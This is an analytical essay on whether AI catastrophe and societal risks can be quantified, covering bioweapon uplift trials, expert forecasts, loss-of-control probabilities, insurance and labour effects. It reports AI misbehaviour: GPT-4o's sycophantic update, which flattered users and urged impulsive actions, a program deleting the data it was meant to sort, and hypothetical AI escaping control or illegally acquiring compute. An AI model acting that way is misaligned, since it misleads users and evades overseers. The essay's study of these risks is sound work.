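In biology, researchers have measured one of the factors directly. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to a group that could search the internet but not use language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

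The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Nobody taught them laboratory methods. They received only the goals and had to work out the procedures and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter, raising it to 2.6 times as high, or having any effect in between.

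To get a more precise estimate, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggested that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect could therefore range from reducing novices' success by about a quarter to more than doubling it, but AI probably helped a little. The team also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, more people completed the step with AI than without. Participants did best at growing cells, with success rates of 68.8 per cent with AI and 55.3 per cent without. In another task, the models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups said that YouTube had helped them most.

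An insurer would be familiar with this kind of evidence. The estimate of 1.4 comes from people doing the work, and it is accurate to within a factor of about 1.9, which is better than the factor of three in the invented example. It also corrects an inference that many people had drawn from models outperforming biologists on exams. But it applies only to novices working alone with models from mid-2025. Trained biologists might benefit more or less, and people who become better at using the models, or who use later ones, may get more help. The trial also did not measure how many people would attempt an attack or how far a pathogen would spread.

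### The probability of an epidemic

Nobody can run trials on those other factors, so forecasters have asked experts about them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Respondents estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change if AI reached certain abilities.

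| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards are protection against jailbreaks and a law requiring companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers and orders. If the estimates are right, the two together would remove most of the additional danger.

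The figures look more exact than they are. Catastrophe would be much closer if half of all non-experts could make influenza virus than if a model had only scored well on a test, yet the median probability of catastrophe is slightly lower in the first case. The difference may mean nothing, but it suggests that a regulator should not rely on the second digit of these figures.

The experts were also wrong about the timing. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the survey, the median respondent expected AI to match the top virologists on the test only after 2030. When the institute checked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it found that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025. The condition under which the experts had forecast a fivefold higher risk was therefore met years before they expected.

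A few months later, however, novices in Hong's trial got only modest help from the leading models of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked forecasters to predict the trial's result, and its *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a median forecast of 27 per cent and an actual result of 5 per cent. Biosecurity and virology experts were less accurate than the generalists. Forecasters had therefore expected AI to pass the test much later, and to help novices much more, than it did. An analyst who multiplied the two estimates might have been roughly right, but only because two large errors happened to offset each other.

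Most forecasters slightly lowered their estimate of the danger after seeing the trial. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, an outbreak would be only twice as likely. This is plausible because laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles.

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, had made such a calculation in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. He supposed that AI increased the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and helped them plan an attack. Using past cases and expert estimates, he concluded that the yearly probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. This implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000/0.0085). A rough calculation from the number of successes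 in the trial gives a largest plausible gain from AI of about 7 percentage points. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably did not provide the 10-point increase Righetti supposed, at least for beginners given eight weeks.

History is little help in checking these probabilities. If people had caused no epidemic of this size in the past 80 years, the yearly probability could still be as high as 3.7 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/80)), well above every figure in the table. Some scientists suspect that the influenza pandemic of 1977, which killed an estimated 700,000 people, began with a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Counting it gives one event in 80 years, or 1.25 per cent a year. The historical rate is therefore either zero or four times the experts' starting estimate, depending on the answer to Knight's question of which cases belong together.

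### Tegmark's call to calculate the loss of control

Records are even scarcer for the danger that an AI system escapes human control. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, nevertheless called on companies in 2025 to calculate the probability of such an escape before they build a system that surpasses people at everything. Tegmark and three of his students call this probability the "Compton constant" in a paper covered by the Guardian report *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. The name refers to the physicist Arthur Compton, who said he had approved the first atomic bomb test after calculating that the odds of a runaway fusion reaction were slightly less than one in three million.

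According to PC Gamer, Tegmark calculated a 90 per cent probability that such an AI would pose a threat to humanity. He said it is "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", and he wants several companies to calculate this probability by a common standard, which he thinks would create political pressure for safety measures.

He is right that a company that gives a number has to show its assumptions, and that others can then challenge them. But the physicists of the 1940s knew which nuclear reactions could occur in air and could calculate how quickly the air would lose heat. Their written analysis gave a margin by which the reaction would fail to sustain itself, not a probability, so even they did not get Compton's figure directly from the physics. AI researchers have no equations that predict whether a system more capable than any existing one will accept correction. SaferAI hopes to extend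 its method to loss of control, but it has tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks, and loss of control has no baseline without AI from which to start. If several companies agreed on a figure, that would not be enough to establish it. Murray and colleagues note, in comparing their human and simulated experts, that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

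## Do probabilities mean anything when the possible harms cannot all be listed?

SaferAI's calculations start from a list of attacks. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can complete such a list for frontier AI, because many of the catastrophes it might cause have never happened and nobody has thought of them. Analysts are therefore missing some of the events as well as their probabilities, and they cannot give a probability to an event they cannot describe.

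They contrast AI with new medicines. When a regulator worries that a drug damages the liver, doctors already know what liver damage is, how to detect it and what it does to a patient, so they only need to find out how often the drug causes it. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems that make such harms countable, and nobody has built the equivalent for AI catastrophes. Past disasters may also be a poor guide, because people tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

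Some probabilities don't require a complete list of possible harms. A life insurer can estimate how many of its 50-year-old customers will die next year without listing all the ways to die, because its records include deaths from every cause. A forecaster could also give a probability that AI will cause more than 1,000 deaths in 2030, by any means. Defining the outcome by its size removes the need for a complete list, but the forecaster still lacks records like the insurer's.

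### Scenario writers and underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues, all at Harvard, propose adding to the list of possible harms one catastrophe at a time. One team would write a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, would estimate its probability and cost. An agency would add the result to its estimate of the total risk, publish both, and commission the next story.

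They take the idea from American terrorism insurance. In 2024, a government programme asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the south-west. No such attack has happened, but insurers know which nearby buildings and workers they cover, so they can estimate the claims. The exercise estimates only the size of the losses, not the probability of the attack, so it is a precedent for only half of the proposal.

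Suppose the underwriters judge that a newly imagined catastrophe would happen once in 200 years and cost $40 billion. Including it raises the total expected loss by $200 million a year. If an analyst who writes no scenarios has a 30 per cent chance of thinking of it, her estimate will on average be $140 million a year lower than one that includes it.

The mathematical model treats this difference as the analyst's error, but it is measured against the underwriters' estimate, not the truth. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero, while acknowledging that an imagined catastrophe provides no "reality check". If the underwriters consistently exaggerate, each new story could make the total less accurate. The proposal separates writers from underwriters partly for this reason, so that the underwriters can give a frightening but implausible story a probability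 close to zero.

Carpenter and colleagues concede that writing scenarios cannot uncover every possible harm. The writers may favour dramatic events or ones that resemble past disasters, and some scenarios may not occur to any of them. Malicious people could learn from the stories, and a misaligned AI might choose actions that it knows people have not imagined. Analysts who have worked through many scenarios may also become overconfident that they have missed little.

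Statisticians can sometimes estimate how much a list leaves out. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a rule that estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The estimate is the share of observations so far that are the only one of their kind. If a database contains 1,000 reports of AI incidents and 30 of them are the only example of their type, the next report has about a 3 per cent chance of being something new. But the rule does not estimate how harmful the new incident will be. It is also reliable only if future incidents arise in the same way as past ones, which may not be true after the release of a much more capable model.

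### Estimates from past cases, theory and opinion

The best-known criticism of probabilities of AI catastrophe concerns the most extreme outcome, human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to governments using such forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions, though not to forecasting as an academic exercise or for private decisions. They argue that a government owes the people it restricts a justification they could reasonably accept, and they consider three ways a forecaster might provide one.

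One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. Car insurers do this with the accidents of similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by about 20 per cent depending on which drivers they count. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparable cases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we cannot learn from any of these whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than people, or lose control of it.

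A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory, even for an event nobody has seen. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and destroy the world's harvests. Forecasters have no comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop. Some assume that an AI as capable as a person will need about as much computation as a human brain, but this assumption is shaky and has no bearing on whether people could control the system.

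The remaining source of probabilities is expert opinion. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The skilled forecasters' median was 0.38 per cent, and a quarter of them gave 1 per cent or more. Narayanan and Kapoor say the written reasons for the forecasts were mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

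Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record cannot be a reason to trust one forecaster over another on very rare events, though it could be on other questions. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never reports a probability below 1 per cent. By their calculation, showing that the other forecaster is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

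These figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores much more than the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the first rule, and if all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1 per cent, roughly 1,000 would be enough. Overestimates of the probability of rare events are therefore easier to detect than the essay claims. But nobody has a record of 1,000 events that resemble the loss of control over AI, and a forecaster who is good at predicting rare earthquakes may have no skill at predicting loss of control.

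Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers. They set aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think those who want to restrict people's freedom bear the burden of proof. They conclude that governments should choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the danger were negligible. But they also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger of extinction. As a commenter on the essay pointed out, it is hard to be confident of that if nobody can estimate the danger.

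The law professor Matthew Tokson replied a few weeks later. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, points out that governments already regulate dangers they cannot quantify precisely, such as pandemics. He also cites a survey in which, he writes, most AI experts gave a probability of at least 10 per cent to extinction or something equally bad. (In a large survey of researchers by the project AI Impacts in 2023, the share was between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question.)

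Tokson also thinks that forecasters can find precedents by dividing human extinction by AI into three steps. The first step is the development of an AI more capable than people, and the precedents are the games and tests in which AI already does better than people. The second is that this AI pursues the wrong goals, which has precedents such as a sorting program that deleted the data it was supposed to sort. The third is that it wipes people out, as humans have wiped out many other species. The forecaster then multiplies the probabilities of the three steps.

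Dividing the question this way shows where people disagree but does not necessarily narrow the disagreement. If reasonable people can put the probability of each of the three parts anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent, the product can be anywhere from 0.1 to 73 per cent. The precedents make each part easier to discuss, but Tokson does not derive a number from any of them.

### Does every decision reveal a probability?

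Many economists and statisticians would say that Narayanan and Kapoor are asking for the wrong kind of justification. In the Bayesian view, a probability is a person's degree of belief, so it does not need a record of similar events. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* notes that every published probability of AI catastrophe is of this kind, and that the Bayesian framework requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. Somebody who gives both rain and no rain a 60 per cent chance, for example, has inconsistent beliefs. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for another that pays a dollar if it doesn't, and she would then lose 20 cents whatever the weather.

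Defenders of this view add that people who have to act cannot avoid probabilities. If a regulator who cares only about average outcomes refuses to spend $1 billion on a measure that would certainly prevent a $1 trillion disaster, she is acting as if the disaster had a probability below one in 1,000. The economist Milton Friedman concluded that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event.

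Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, accepts that choices can reveal subjective probabilities but denies that this eliminates uncertainty. An observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but nobody would conclude that the dogs know the odds. Similarly, if someone bets on drawing a blue ball from an urn with an unknown mixture of blue and green balls, we learn something about the person but nothing about the urn.

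Choices do not always reveal a consistent probability, either. The economist Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961 that many people would rather bet on an urn they know is split evenly between two colours than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. If they were acting on probabilities, they would have to believe that each colour had less than a 50 per cent chance in the unknown urn, which is impossible when there are only two colours. Strict Bayesians call this behaviour irrational, but it is still evidence against Friedman's claim about how people behave.

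The Bayesian view is right that a regulator cannot avoid acting on some judgement about probability. But a regulator who must defend a decision in public also needs to show why others should share that judgement. Showing that the judgement is consistent is not enough, because two people can both be consistent even if one gives extinction a 0.01 per cent chance and the other gives it 50 per cent.

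Sunstein thinks complete uncertainty is rare in regulation, because officials can often at least put a probability within a range. Sometimes they can decide without any probabilities. For example, a rule that costs $100 million is worth having if its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion. But comparing ranges doesn't help officials decide about a technology whose costs and benefits could both be anything from zero to $900 billion.

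For such cases, Tokson recommends the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein says the rule can be rational, but only if the worst outcome is much worse than the alternatives and avoiding it requires giving up relatively little. Suppose that, compared with a ban, allowing a new technology could bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. A regulator following maximin would ban it, giving up the possible $2 billion to avoid a much smaller loss. Eliminating the worst outcomes of AI could also mean giving up large gains in health and wealth. The rule therefore supports basic safety requirements, such as those in the Californian bill that Tokson favoured and the governor later vetoed, more strongly than it supports halting AI altogether.

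Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, needs a known harm to guard against, as any precaution does. If a regulator who cannot list the harms takes extinction as the worst outcome, maximin favours neither allowing AI nor banning it, because a ban might also lead to extinction, for example through a pandemic that AI would have helped to stop.

### Evidence that fits both sides

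Bayesians usually expect people with different starting beliefs to agree more as evidence accumulates. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that this may not happen with AI. It calls a probability canonical if the evidence leads all reasonable scientific approaches to roughly the same figure. The probability of a large asteroid impact is canonical because astronomers keep measuring orbits, and the measurements eventually outweigh their starting beliefs.

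The argument uses Bayes's rule, which multiplies the odds between two theories by how much better one of them predicted the evidence:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under theory A / probability of the evidence under theory B)

Suppose the chance that AI causes extinction is 20 per cent under theory A and 0.1 per cent under theory B, but both theories predict no danger until AI surpasses people at nearly everything. AI had not done so by the end of 2025, so both predicted that humanity would survive the year. The probability of survival under A divided by the probability under B is therefore 1, and somebody who began the year thinking A four times as likely as B should still have thought so at the end.

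The post goes too far when it claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would not change people's starting beliefs. If a theory puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent every year, the probability of ten safe years is 35 per cent and of thirty only 4 per cent, so safe years would soon count against it. The argument does work for theories in which the danger begins only when AI reaches some future level of ability, and many of the most worrying theories are of this kind.

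People may also interpret the same event in opposite ways. Suppose a company's model finds many unknown security flaws, as GPT-6 Astra did in a few tests. Someone who thinks AI is becoming too powerful to control will become more worried, while someone who expects governments to act once warned may become less worried. More evidence of this sort could increase their disagreement.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* recommends that people with rival theories look for an event that they all think would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing power on its own. They must also agree beforehand that seeing this event should raise everyone's estimate of the risk. If their theories imply different chances of seeing it within five years, whether it happens in that time will be evidence about which theory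 is right. The method cannot help with a catastrophe whose warning signs nobody has thought of.

### A die with three hidden faces

A forecaster who says 25 per cent may have strong evidence for that figure or almost none. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to make the difference visible. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.)

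Suppose you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You know that at least one of the six faces has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to the degree 1/6, which Lohn calls belief. The three hidden faces might also have stars, so the evidence leaves a star possible to the degree 4/6, which he calls plausibility. The gap of 3/6 between the two measures your ignorance, and it would shrink to zero if you saw all the faces. If you counted only the faces you have seen, you might say the probability is 1/3, which would not show this ignorance.

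Lohn suggests that AI experts state three numbers that add up to 1: how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it will not, and how much they don't know. A probability of 25 per cent could correspond to 0.25, 0.75 and 0 if the expert claims no ignorance. It could also correspond to 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 if the expert has slightly more evidence against a catastrophe than for it but knows almost nothing. The plausibility of catastrophe, which is the first number plus the third, is 25 per cent in the first case and 99.7 per cent in the second.

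A decision-maker can often act on such a range. Suppose that rolling a star would cost you $6 million and you want to keep your average loss as low as possible. Insurance against a star is worth buying below $1 million, since the average loss is at least that much, and not worth buying above $4 million, since the average loss is at most that much. If the insurance costs $2 million, you can't tell from the range whether to buy it, but you could pay to see another face. If that face has a star, the range narrows to between 2/6 and 4/6, and the insurance is worth at least its price. If it is blank, the range becomes 1/6 to 3/6, and you still can't tell.

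Lohn warns that when experts disagree, belief and plausibility cannot always serve as lower and upper limits on a probability. Suppose one expert is 90 per cent certain of a catastrophe, another is 90 per cent certain that there will be none, and each admits to 10 per cent ignorance. Dempster's rule, the standard way of combining such judgements, discards the part where they contradict each other and rescales the rest. It gives a belief in a catastrophe of 47 per cent and a plausibility of 53 per cent. The combined ignorance is only about 5 per cent, although a policymaker who has heard the two experts contradict each other should probably feel less certain than either of them. She would learn more by looking at their numbers separately.

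The die also has a known number of faces, but an AI expert cannot count the harms she has failed to list, so her figure for her own ignorance is itself a guess. Asking for that figure is still useful, because a single probability hides the guess.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so their decisions might seem a good test of whether AI risk is calculable. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liability for AI. Berkley's exclusion would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG told regulators that claims would probably become more likely over time, but told the newspaper that it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional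 exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

Insurers were cautious partly because they did not understand how the models work. An executive at the insurer Mosaic called their outputs "too much of a black box". Insurers were also concerned that many customers might claim at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could pay for a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not for losses at thousands of companies caused by a fault in one AI provider's model.

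Only the first of these reasons suggests that the risk is incalculable. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a known 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI error. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the errors are independent, it will pay between about $80 million and $120 million in 19 years out of 20. But if all the customers use the same model, and the model has a 1 per cent chance a year of failing for all of them at once, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and owe $10 billion in a year when the model fails. Each customer's risk and the insurer's average annual payout are the same in both cases and equally well known, but an insurer with $1 billion in reserve could sell only the first kind of cover. Private insurers in the United States long avoided covering homes against floods for similar reasons, although engineers can estimate how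 often many rivers will flood.

An insurer may also exclude AI because it never charged for that risk in its existing policies. Some insurers already sell separate cover. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that pays for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The policy might pay, for example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 to 85 per cent. Armilla can measure this narrow risk by testing the tool beforehand.

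Insurers can cover a risk without being able to calculate it. American insurers sell terrorism cover under a law that commits the government to paying much of the cost of a very large attack. Even without government support, an insurer can cover a poorly understood danger by charging a high price and limiting what it will pay. If the limit is $10 million, the insurer needs to estimate how often losses will occur and how large they will be up to that amount. It does not need to work out whether the worst loss would be $1 billion or $1 trillion, so its price contains no information about the catastrophes that worry regulators most.

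## Which effects on people and society appear only after release?

A start-up can test a chatbot's accuracy before insuring it, but nobody can test in advance how daily use of such models by millions of people will change whom companies hire or how pupils learn to write. These effects depend on people's habits and institutions as much as on the model, and calculating them is the last of the five steps from compute to society.

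Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, describes four limits of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. A benchmark may cover only the abilities people already know about. Its results may not hold where people use the model, because a busy office or hospital is hard to recreate in a laboratory. It may also fail to measure what it is meant to measure, and Mollen notes that some tests of "fairness" or "safety" do not clearly define those words. Finally, some consequences, such as the loss of jobs to automation, cannot be measured in the technology itself.

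Better tests can reduce the problems of coverage, realism and definition, which all contribute to the evaluation gap. They cannot measure job losses, because those depend on how employers use the model. One company could use a model to replace its junior staff, while another could use the same model to take on more work and hire.

Mollen considers expert forecasts of such effects too speculative to replace experience. He thinks language models are harder to learn about beforehand than most technologies, because nobody fully understands their inner workings and larger models may have unexpected abilities.

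Mollen therefore argues that some knowledge has to come from trials in real settings. New York City's schools have tried out language models for planning lessons, and the US Defense Department has compared five models at tasks such as finding internal information. Trials like these can show which model suits an organisation and what rules its staff need. He means deliberate research of this kind, and sets aside van de Poel's broader idea that introducing a technology is itself an experiment.

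### The same model in different hands

Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of extinction forecasts, go further in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argue that, with a few exceptions, whether a model is safe depends on where and how people use it.

The main example is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks someone into opening a harmful attachment or web page. The email may contain only a note that a project is due today and the details are attached. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. A model would have to refuse to write ordinary office email to be certain not to help with phishing. It also cannot detect whether an essay question is someone's homework.

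Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, as email filters are. A risk calculation then has to include those defences. If criminals send a million AI-written phishing emails and filters stop 99 per cent of them, 10,000 arrive. Improving the filters to stop 99.9 per cent cuts that to 1,000, so the danger falls by a factor of ten with no change to the model.

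The essay allows for exceptions. Some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, so developers should train models to refuse to produce it. Studying the model by itself also makes sense when people might rely on wrong medical or legal advice. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket statements on either side and argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it.

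The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. How much a developer can do within the model itself depends on how much refusals would hurt honest users. A model that refused to write attacks on unknown browser flaws would inconvenience some security researchers, but one that refused to write emails would be useless to most people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can run many tests and a trial with real users and still release a model it regrets, as OpenAI did with an update of GPT-4o. It sent the update to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. "Sycophancy" is the term for a model's tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each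 week, according to the company's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

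Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, programming, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. It also gave the new version to a small number of ordinary users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one.

The only warning came from the experts who try out each model by hand. Some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the danger in GPT-4o for some time and its published rules for its models discouraged such behaviour. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but OpenAI had not yet added that work to its pre-release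 checks. The update had good scores, and OpenAI released it despite a few experts' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

A larger user trial would probably not have changed the decision, because the trial measured which version people liked, and the fault was that the model had become too good at pleasing them. If 55 per cent of people prefer the flattering version, a trial with 1,000 people would measure that share to within about 3 percentage points, and one with 100,000 people would measure it to within about 0.3. Both results would favour release.

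OpenAI watched users' reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flattering model had been in use for about five days. These details come from OpenAI's own account, in which it does not report how many people complained or whether anyone was harmed.

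OpenAI already knew that models could be sycophantic and could have tested for it. It has since said that it will test for sycophancy, and that it will block a release over behaviour problems even when it cannot measure them exactly. But it also admitted that it had underestimated how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Flattery can do more harm in those conversations than in ones about a spreadsheet, because somebody who is thinking of leaving a marriage may act on it. Testers can measure how much a model flatters people, but they cannot find out in a laboratory what people will ask it a year later.

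### Users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that about 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.15 per cent seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. These groups overlap. With the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in spring 2025, the first two figures would correspond to 350,000 and 750,000 people a week.

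Small trials can miss changes in rare outcomes, just as they can miss rare harmful answers. Suppose a new model doubled the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07 to 0.14 per cent. A developer would need about 34,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

Even with hundreds of millions of users, the estimates are rough. Suppose that 700 in a million users are in crisis, and that a program finds 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. For every million users, it will flag 630 correctly and 999 by mistake, so the share in crisis will appear to be 0.16 per cent, more than twice the true 0.07 per cent. OpenAI warns that its figures may change substantially as its methods improve.

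The figures show how many people may depend on ChatGPT giving a good answer, but not whether it caused anyone's illness. In any group of 500 million people, some will be suicidal in a given week, and lonely or ill people may turn to a chatbot more often than others. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who do not use it.

OpenAI used this knowledge to improve the model. More than 170 clinicians helped it define and rate good answers, and it estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable answers by 65 per cent in real conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations of this kind, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27 to 92 per cent. What counts as acceptable is somewhat unclear, since clinicians rating the same answers agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the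 time. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. It learned from use how often such situations occur, so it can now measure how a model handles them before release.

### Are companies hiring fewer young people because of AI?

OpenAI can at least read what its users write, whereas economists who study employment can see from payroll records that a company has hired fewer people, but not why.

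Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from the American company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent.

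More experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the study found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. Companies mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, rather than those where people use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, although the difference was roughly back to its earlier level by late 2022. When they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 to 9 percentage points. For 2022 to 2024, a national survey showed a gap of about 2 points, compared with 13 in the payroll records. In professional, information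 and financial services, however, the two sources showed nearly the same gap.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, propose working from home as the main cause instead. It makes beginners harder to supervise and slows their learning, so companies have a reason to prefer experienced staff. It is also most common in the office jobs most exposed to AI. Across occupations, exposure to working from home and exposure to AI have a correlation of 0.77.

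Such a high correlation makes it easy to blame the wrong cause. Suppose a given increase in exposure to remote work reduces the share of junior people among new hires by 5 percentage points, and AI has no effect. A researcher who measured only exposure to AI would still find that an equally large increase in AI exposure was associated with a fall of about 3.9 points (0.77 × 5). Likewise, if AI were the real cause and she measured only exposure to remote work, the fall would appear to come from remote work.

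Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they analysed exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, each seemed to reduce the junior share of new hires by around 5 points by 2025. When they analysed them together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Companies and regions that had advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer beginners.

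The Stanford team repeated this analysis as closely as its payroll data allowed, and found that exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the share of young people among new hires. It also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people cannot easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and classified people as junior by their role instead of their age.

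The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not the cause. But in the payroll data, young people in jobs exposed to AI also fell behind in occupations where few workers have degrees, so comparing people by education may miss an effect of AI.

What employers and governments should do depends on the cause. If it is mainly remote work, employers can bring beginners into the office more often and give them mentors. This would help much less if companies no longer needed beginners. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out large effects of AI on employment, since they studied only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025. The University of Warwick's *Remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* calls for detailed data on which workplaces actually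 use AI. The Stanford researchers could not match such data to their records because ADP had removed the companies' names.

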